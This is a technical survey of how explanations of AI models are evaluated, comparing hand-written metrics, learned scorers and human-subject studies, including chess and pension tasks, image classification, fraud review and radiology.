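A hand-written metric measures quality in the same way for every explanation. Sparsity, for example, counts a change of smell and a change of cap colour as one change each, although a person may find one much more convincing than the other. A scorer trained on people's ratings can learn this difference. It can also learn that what people want from an explanation depends on the subject, which no single formula with a fixed direction can express.

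PASTA allows a rough comparison between a trained scorer and hand-written metrics on the same set of ratings. On the first question, the scorer reached a rank correlation of 0.50, while the strongest hand-written metric reached about 0.33 and most were far lower. The scorer had three advantages over the formulas in the counterfactual study: it had thousands of training examples, it had access to the picture that raters saw, and it was trained to predict the rating itself.

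Training on ratings has also worked for counterfactual explanations. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), language models predicted whether each explanation's average human rating was low, medium or high. Llama 3 70B was right 59% of the time before training on human ratings and 81% after. The 81% is uncertain because the test used only six hand-picked explanations, each scored on eight qualities. Still, a language model can use the meaning of the features, which a count of changed features ignores.

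### Whether satisfaction tracks quality

Even a metric that predicted people's ratings perfectly would only be as useful as those ratings. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that nearly any explanation, good or bad, raises satisfaction, so higher satisfaction than in a group given no explanations proves very little. They tested this by teaching chess tactics to people recruited online.

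Participants solved up to ten practice chess puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. After a mistake in practice, a computer assistant recommended the best move. One group received no explanation. A second received a placebic explanation, which sounds like a reason but gives no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received an actionable explanation, which names a tactic the player can use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests how people respond to explanations, not the output of any explanation method.

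The actionable group did significantly better on the test puzzles than the placebic group. But among the 96 participants who answered the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant or the perceived power of the explanations. The survey alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer explanations that named the fork over ones that said nothing of substance.

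The placebic group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations, so the experiment does not support the abstract's broader claim that any explanation raises satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed participants because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a modest difference.

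*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) repeats the comparison with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to claim a US state pension. Actionable explanations again led to better results than placebic ones. This time the researchers tested directly for equal satisfaction with the assistant, and found that the two groups' ratings matched to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Placebic explanations again did not raise satisfaction above that of the group without explanations, though this comparison covers only satisfaction with the practice session because that group had no explanations to rate.

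Satisfaction with the practice was more clearly linked to participants' own success, with smaller test errors going with higher satisfaction (a correlation of −0.39). Participants had seen their errors and bonus pay after every answer, so they probably judged the practice by how well the test had gone.

Other studies conflict on whether explanations please people. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), by contrast, people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with none. Satisfaction seems to depend on many things besides an explanation's quality, and it may rise, fall or stay the same when an explanation is added.

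This limits what a scorer like PASTA's can achieve even if its accuracy improves. A perfect scorer trained on the satisfaction ratings from the pension experiment would give placebic and actionable explanations the same marks, although only the actionable ones improved people's choices. To show that a scorer predicts benefit as well as ratings, its predictions would have to match measurements of how well people perform a task with each explanation.

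## Experiments on what people can do with an explanation

Researchers test whether an explanation is useful by giving people a task and comparing those who see the explanation with those who don't. The experiments in this section use simplified tasks, such as judging whether a classifier is right or predicting its output. Most also score the explanations with standard metrics, so we can check whether people do the task better with explanations that score higher.

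### Judging whether a classifier is right

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 people online to judge whether an image classifier, ResNet-34, had labelled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show familiar things, and 159 saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence, a short definition of the label and three typical images of that class. Some also saw a heatmap or the three training images of that class most similar to the photograph. Each condition had at least 30 people, and each person answered 30 scored questions.

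| Additional explanation | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from an object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, showing people similar images worked significantly better than showing them the output of Grad-CAM or the object detector. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. The object detector has no access to the classifier, so any information Grad-CAM gives about the classifier made no detectable difference to people's judgements.

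On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when shown either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than when given no explanation. On the unaltered dog photographs, people with either explanation accepted about 73% of the labels, compared with 67% for people without one. Their accuracy was higher on correct labels (just over 79%, compared with 75%) but lower on wrong labels (about 33%, compared with 42%).

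These averages depend heavily on the mix of photographs. In each dataset, the network labelled 150 photographs correctly and 150 wrongly, and another 150 were adversarial (altered slightly by the researchers to make the network fail). Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on dog breeds.

In ordinary use most labels are right, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the original datasets. On ImageNet, people then reached 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap, while a rule that accepted every label above a set confidence reached 80.8%. On dog breeds, people did best with similar images, which had made them less accurate on the balanced test. They reached 82.9%, slightly above the rule's 81.1%. But the reweighted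 figures depend on few answers. For example, confident, correct labels make up 71% of the real dog data, and only 50 of the test photographs represent them.

In a smaller experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, the six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. This fits the ImageNet result for lay users, but a gap this size between such small groups could be due to chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, also found that heatmaps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation in direct comparisons.

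### Correlations across images and across methods

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people did better when a heatmap matched the annotated box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy correlated with IoU at 0.22, with the pointing game at 0.21, and with a localisation test that requires an IoU above 0.5 at 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dog images and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. They conclude that these metrics are poor indicators of how well people perform with heatmaps.

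It would be easy to infer that ranking methods by IoU is pointless, but these figures do not directly show that. Each correlation runs across 150 photographs explained by a single method. It describes whether people do better on the photographs where that method's heatmap fits the box, and not whether they do better with a method whose heatmaps fit the box more closely on average. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example:

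| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: IoU | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Method A: people who judge correctly | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Method B: IoU | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Method B: people who judge correctly | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Within each method, the correlation between IoU and accuracy is zero. But the method with the higher average IoU also helps people more, so IoU ranks the two methods correctly.

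The correlations also cover only photographs that the network labelled correctly, because the annotated box marks the true object and doesn't show where a heatmap for a wrong label should point. This leaves out the cases where an explanation could help someone catch a mistake. People rarely misjudged the remaining photographs, and with Grad-CAM on ImageNet they accepted 89% of the correct labels, so there was little variation for a metric to predict.

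Each photograph also had only about two judges per condition, so its measured accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. For example, if people's true success rate varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as roughly 0.22. Even 0.36 is a weak correlation, so the main finding about individual heatmaps probably holds. People often judged correctly even when the heatmap's IoU was below 0.2, presumably because they could see for themselves what was in the photograph.

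### Predicting what a network will do

In forward simulation, people predict the network's output whether or not it is correct, so recognising the object helps them less. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this task to compare six heatmap methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images came without heatmaps, since a heatmap might reveal the output without helping participants understand the network.

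The first of three tasks repeated the husky experiment, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third used two fox species that a standard ImageNet network often confused. For the huskies and foxes, half of the network's outputs were wrong, so people who simply named the animal would score 50%. After screening, each task had about 240 participants, or 30 per condition.

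Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

Utility = accuracy after studying with heatmaps / accuracy after studying without them

For the huskies, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5% over the three tests and those who had seen none averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34. The control in the last row of the table is a heatmap of visually striking areas, made without using the network. Asterisks mark significant improvements over no heatmap.

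| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps suit a network that uses a large area such as snow, while detailed ones suit a network that uses the veins or edges of a leaf. They also infer from the control that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin because the control scored only slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third.

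No method helped with the foxes. The proposed reason is that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the network's output, but not what about that part mattered. Someone may learn that the ears matter without learning whether pointed or rounded ears lead to the output "kit fox". Similarly, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

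To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. The published correlations across the six methods are −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. The husky correlation is strong, but similarity was one of three hypotheses that the researchers tried after seeing which heatmaps had failed, so the result needs repeating on new tasks.

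Faithfulness, another of the three, did not predict utility, whether measured by deletion, insertion or a third metric. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues warn that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful, but six methods are too few to support that warning.

### Ratings, tasks and metrics in one experiment

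Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared people's ratings, their task performance and seven metrics for the same heatmaps. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of images in that class the network labelled correctly and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

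| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error of the estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People with Grad-CAM made significantly better estimates than the other two groups and significantly better predictions than the LIME group, but Guided Backpropagation had the best scores on most metrics. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Similarly, in the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, satisfaction did not distinguish explanations that taught people something from those that did not.

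Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the heatmaps were displayed. Its heatmaps appeared over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's without one, although the original photograph always appeared just above. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can show that one method led to better performance than another, but not that any of them was useful. On the single photographs, even the best group did not do much better than guessing, which would give an error rate of about 50%.

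The number of metrics each method wins is also uncertain. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as good, which gives Grad-CAM one of its two wins. But sparseness measures usually give higher values to more concentrated maps, and Guided Backpropagation's thin lines scored 0.81, against 0.43 for Grad-CAM's broad patches. If a high score should count as good instead, Guided Backpropagation leads on five of the seven metrics, and the metrics disagree slightly more with performance.

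In one respect, the results support localisation metrics more than the earlier study did. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, people made smaller errors on classes where more of the heatmap's importance fell inside the annotated box. However, this comparison covers only 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated more than 50 answers about the same class as separate evidence and probably overstated the certainty of the link. Like the correlations across photographs, the link also concerns differences within a method.

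### Why a few methods are not enough

To test whether a metric ranks methods by usefulness, a study needs a correlation across methods. Each method supplies only one data point, its average score paired with its users' average performance. Recruiting more people makes each point more precise but does not add points. The table shows how strong a correlation must be to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

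| Number of methods | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.811 |
| 17 | 0.482 |
| 29 | 0.367 |

If the true correlation between a metric and usefulness were 0.5, the metric would be a moderately good guide, but a study of six methods would detect the correlation only about one time in six. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 29 methods. With six methods, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true correlations from about −0.8 to 0.8.

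Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit when they compared six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Two of their measures of how well people understood the models' features had a correlation of 0.80, but it was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The earlier study of huskies, leaves and foxes compared six heatmap methods per task, so the fact that it found no link with faithfulness is weak evidence that none exists. With three methods, as in the experiment by Kares and colleagues, only an almost perfect correlation would be significant.

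A metric also can't predict which method will help people most if they do about equally well with all of them. In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, average accuracy with the three kinds of heatmap differed by less than two percentage points. With about 30 people per group, a difference would have to be around twice that size to be statistically significant.

Methods differ in appearance as well as in score, so a more faithful heatmap may help people less because it is harder to read. Comparing more methods would average out some of these differences and need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method per task, so testing 29 methods would cost about $1,450 per task.

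### Changing only the quality of the heatmap

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the quality of the explanation directly. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered at random, then added a peak or a valley to a stretch of 30 points. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The random part of each curve contained bumps of similar size, so people could not easily tell which bump mattered without a heatmap.

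The 200 participants saw heatmaps that highlighted a stretch of the curve. In one group, the highlight exactly matched the stretch with the added peak or valley. In the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. All the heatmaps had the same colours and the same kind of noise, so only the highlight's position differed. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

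| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons before collecting the data. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, which means two extra mistakes in 20 curves.

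| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Accuracy fell |
| 85% to 70% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | No fall of 0.10 or more |

The experiment therefore shows that a large enough drop in quality makes people worse at predicting the AI. It does not show whether a drop from 100% to 85% matters, because the interval includes both no change and a loss of nearly three curves in 20.

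Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that the group with 70% overlap was already within 0.044 of chance, so accuracy had almost no room to fall further. The result does not show that people can tolerate a heatmap with 55% overlap as well as one with 70%, because neither heatmap was much use to them.

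The 70% heatmaps were surprisingly unhelpful, since the highlighted stretch still covered most of the peak or valley. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it. The shifted heatmaps may have hurt performance by making the rule harder to discover during practice. Only the group with perfect heatmaps rose clearly above chance in that phase. Testing this would require a group that practised with perfect heatmaps and then switched to shifted ones.

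### Why perfect heatmaps failed many people

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants in that group predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. The heatmap showed which stretch of the curve mattered, but not whether it contained a peak or a valley, or that this was the feature to look for. Participants had to work that out from the feedback. Knowing where to look but not what to look for may also explain the failure with the foxes.

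Only 14 of the 51 named the right pattern afterwards. Others mentioned the general trend of the curve, how much it varied or where the highlighted stretch was. Six described only the heatmap, so they may have been trying to read the answer from the colours. Baer and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why so many people failed. Some curves may also have been ambiguous, because the random part could partly hide the added peak or valley.

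People who could predict the AI could not always describe its rule. Of the 23 people with high scores, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to put the rule into words. An evaluation based only on people's descriptions of the rule would have missed nearly half of those who could predict the AI well.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group shown heatmaps with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was barely distinguishable from guessing. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Correlations between ratings and accuracy were weak to moderate in the perfect-heatmap group (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly near zero in the other groups.

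### Small differences or easy tasks

Large gaps in score may matter to users while small ones do not, which would reconcile these experiments. Baer and colleagues point out that the earlier studies compared methods whose scores were often close. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, for instance, the share of importance inside the annotated box ranged only from 0.39 to 0.44.

Another possibility is that people could solve the earlier tasks without the explanation, so its quality hardly mattered. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by hiding the class names, because people could otherwise choose the right label for an everyday object just by looking at it. Participants saw four predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they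 saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues measured how well people do on an existing test without the information they are supposed to use. In the test, people see images that strongly or weakly activate one unit of a network, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative images, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%. People still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. In the original test, people had scored 83% for the first network and 80% for the second, but the second ranks higher when the scores are measured against these new baselines.

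The ease of the task is a good explanation for the weak correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet, where people could recognise most of the objects. It does not explain the results for huskies and leaves, where prior knowledge helped little. Several heatmaps clearly improved people's predictions on those images, but faithfulness scores did not track the improvement. More likely reasons are the small number of methods and the differences in how their heatmaps look.

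The experiment with artificial curves avoided both problems and found an effect, so it is the best evidence here that a heatmap's quality can matter to the people who use it. Small differences may matter too. The estimated loss between 100% and 85% overlap was 0.066, nearly as large as the 0.081 between 85% and 70%, and a larger study might well confirm the smaller loss. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is worse than none.

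Two stretches of equal length that overlap by 85% have an IoU of 0.74, and the IoU falls to 0.54 at 70% overlap and 0.38 at 55%. Gaps between real methods can be much smaller than any step in this experiment. On the object photographs in Saliency-Bench, the six methods' IoUs with ResNet-18 differed by less than 0.05. This comparison is rough, because a person can still recognise a cat when a heatmap misses half of it. Still, nothing in these experiments suggests that choosing the top method from such a close group would help a user. But the gap between the best and worst methods in CLEVR-XAI was large enough that it could plausibly matter to a user.

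The simulated AI also used exactly the stretch that served as the annotation, so a heatmap that overlapped more with the annotation was always more faithful. With outlines drawn by people, more overlap does not always mean a more faithful heatmap, so the experiment does not show that heatmaps closer to such outlines would help anyone predict what a model will do.

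## Trials with professionals doing their own work

The experiments with lay people used tasks that anyone could learn in minutes. Fraud analysts and radiologists know their subject and have information besides an AI's output, so explanations may affect them differently. Trials of such professionals doing their usual work are rare, and most have very few participants.

### Fraud review with and without explanations

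An online retailer's fraud model gives every payment a risk score. Software approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and human analysts review those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed such payments, first with the payment details alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which traces how a score changes along the branches of decision trees.

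Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. The second trial used the true fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the payments in the first were fraudulent. The analysts could now also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. In two new conditions, they saw meaningless explanations that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

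The main measure in the second trial was lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counted as a loss of $300, and blocking a genuine one as a loss of $80. Accuracy was a poor measure at the true fraud rate, because someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

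| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per payment | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
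| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts less accurate in the first trial, but under the realistic design of the second it made them more accurate. The conclusion about explanations changed much less. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations significantly improved accuracy in the first trial, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Pooling the three methods gives an accuracy of 58% against 51%, with a p-value of roughly 0.06, which at least hints at a benefit.

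That hint disappeared in the second trial, which had 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300. None of the three methods significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of rose from 24% with the score alone to 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME.

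The analysts reported less confidence with the meaningless explanations than with the real ones, so they could tell that the meaningless ones were poor. But their decisions were about as good with either kind, which suggests that they made little use of any explanation.

Both trials ran the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences. In the second trial, the analysts saw the SHAP explanations before any others and the meaningless ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Three people are also too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were all the organisation had available.

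### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Programs that compute Shapley values differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Suppose a credit model's risk score falls by 0.01 for every extra 1,000 of income, and an applicant earns 30,000. If the program replaces a missing income with zero, the applicant's income contributes −0.30 and seems to lower the risk. If it uses the average income of 50,000 instead, the same income contributes +0.20 and seems to raise the risk. Both numbers are correct, but the first is relative to someone with no income and the second to someone with an average income.

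Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether this choice matters to the people who read the explanations. They compared eight versions:

| Version | What stands in for an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average |
| Uniform | A random value from a fixed range |
| Marginal | Values from a real case, with all absent features taken from the same case |
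| Joint-marginal | Values from real cases, with each absent feature drawn separately |
| Conditional | Values from real cases that resemble this one in the features still present |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that would get a different output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from real cases whose output falls in a chosen range |

An exact calculation has to cover every combination of present and absent features. The study's fraud data had 54 features, which gives about 18 quadrillion combinations. Existing programs take different shortcuts, so their explanations could differ because of the shortcut rather than the definition. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of neural network to estimate the values for every version.

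This control worked better for some versions than for others. The networks identified the same most important feature as a slower, more precise calculation 80% to 90% of the time for six versions, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. The results for those two versions may therefore partly reflect estimation errors.

The 37 participants reviewed cases 3,735 times in total. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on card fraud, income and risks in pregnancy. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four most important features, short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the data for the case. The interface was identical for every version, but some cases came without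 an explanation. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

### Odds ratios for accuracy, clarity and confidence

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report these outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. If people felt strongly confident in half of their decisions without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean they felt strongly confident in about 61% of their decisions with explanations.

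In the table below, accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, while clarity is relative to the average explanation. Lower deletion scores are better. Asterisks mark odds ratios that differ significantly from 1.

| Version | Deletion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57* | 1.20 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79* | 1.02 |
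| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52* | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58* |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68* | 1.30* |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49* |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55* |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but four raised confidence. Confidence rose most with the conditional and counterfactual versions, whose values the networks estimated least accurately, so imprecise explanations can apparently still make people more confident.

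The trial does not rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The odds ratio for the joint-marginal version is 1.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to being right about 76% to 87% of the time with them.

The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. Its odds ratio for clarity was 0.57, so if 70% of average explanations were clear, about 57% of its explanations would be. The filtered conditional version scored best on the insertion test, and participants also rated it confusing. Across all eight versions, better deletion scores had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with lower clarity. With only eight versions, this correlation is well short of significance, so it does not show that faithful explanations confuse people.

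A second analysis compared individual explanations, which gave it far more data. After controlling for case difficulty and participant experience, it found that none of the standard metrics had a positive association with clarity or confidence. This is better evidence that the metrics cannot substitute for people's reactions.

Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, and Feedzai employees also took part in both earlier fraud trials. The company has little obvious reason to want explanations to fail, so bias towards a negative result seems unlikely. But the three trials are not independent, and outsiders cannot check the fraud data because it is proprietary. The audit also covers only tabular data, meaning rows of named features, in a controlled setting, and it cannot show whether people would learn to use explanations better over months of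 work.

### Automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in these results. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites Mosier and colleagues, who formally define this bias as using automated cues instead of looking carefully oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

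*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect or missing alerts increased them by 86.6% compared with having no alerts.

The audit did not directly measure automation bias, which would have required comparing how often people accepted wrong outputs with and without explanations, as Nguyen and colleagues did for lay users judging dog breeds. People in the audit were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the right answer. They may have followed the score, but these cases may also have been harder for everyone.

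In the second fraud trial, the analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three explanation methods. The difference was not significant, and each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments.

Higher confidence without higher accuracy can do harm even if people do not follow the AI more often. A confident analyst has less reason to check a customer's history or ask a colleague, and a manager has less reason to question a decision that sounds certain. But in the second fraud trial, the analysts did not pass on significantly fewer payments when explanations made them more confident.

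An annotated test set cannot measure this harm, because nobody uses the explanations to make decisions. A bar chart gets the same score whether it makes readers more or less careful.

### Radiologists and pneumothorax

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) asked three radiologists to look for a pneumothorax on 160 chest X-rays, 110 of which showed one. One radiologist had more than ten years' experience, and the other two were in their first and fourth years of training. The radiologists judged each X-ray first with the network's prediction, then again with a heatmap.

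Seventy of the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and seventy from TMME, a method that combines attention across a transformer's layers. Ten were artificial maps drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax, and ten were random.

| | Before the heatmap | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces recognised, all heatmaps | 211 of 330 (64%) | 216 of 330 (65%) |
| Pneumothoraces recognised, TMME only | 83 of 135 (61%) | 86 of 135 (64%) |
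| Healthy X-rays judged correctly, all heatmaps | 126 of 150 (84%) | 126 of 150 (84%) |

The heatmaps added a net five correct judgements out of 480, and Grad-CAM brought no improvement. Wollek and colleagues describe the gain as improved sensitivity, but a second look at the same X-ray could easily have produced it, and no group looked twice without a heatmap.

The radiologists found TMME useful in 47% of their votes and Grad-CAM in 39%. TMME also did better on every metric, including a deletion test (0.04 against 0.12, where lower is better). The metrics and the ratings favoured the same method, but diagnosis differed little between the two methods.

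The random maps could have shown whether any heatmap would have had the same effect, but the published tables do not list them separately. The tables list 20 artificial maps, ten of them for X-rays on which the network had missed the pneumothorax. Those ten may be the random ones, because the radiologists found them useful in only 4 of 30 votes, which would be surprising for maps that marked the disease correctly. Even separate figures would cover only 30 judgements, from three readers on ten random maps.

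*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that standard, the pneumothorax study is weak evidence for or against heatmaps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* is also weak evidence, because it tested only three radiologists. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but like the readers in the pneumothorax study, they had already read the same scans without heatmaps.

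Across the 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues found that heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations that used examples or medical concepts had more promising results.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's predictions, then again with explanations that named the visual signs dermatologists use and showed where they were. Average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did no better. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the dermatologists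 had already seen the images when they got the explanations.

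## A shared test scored by whether an investigator succeeds

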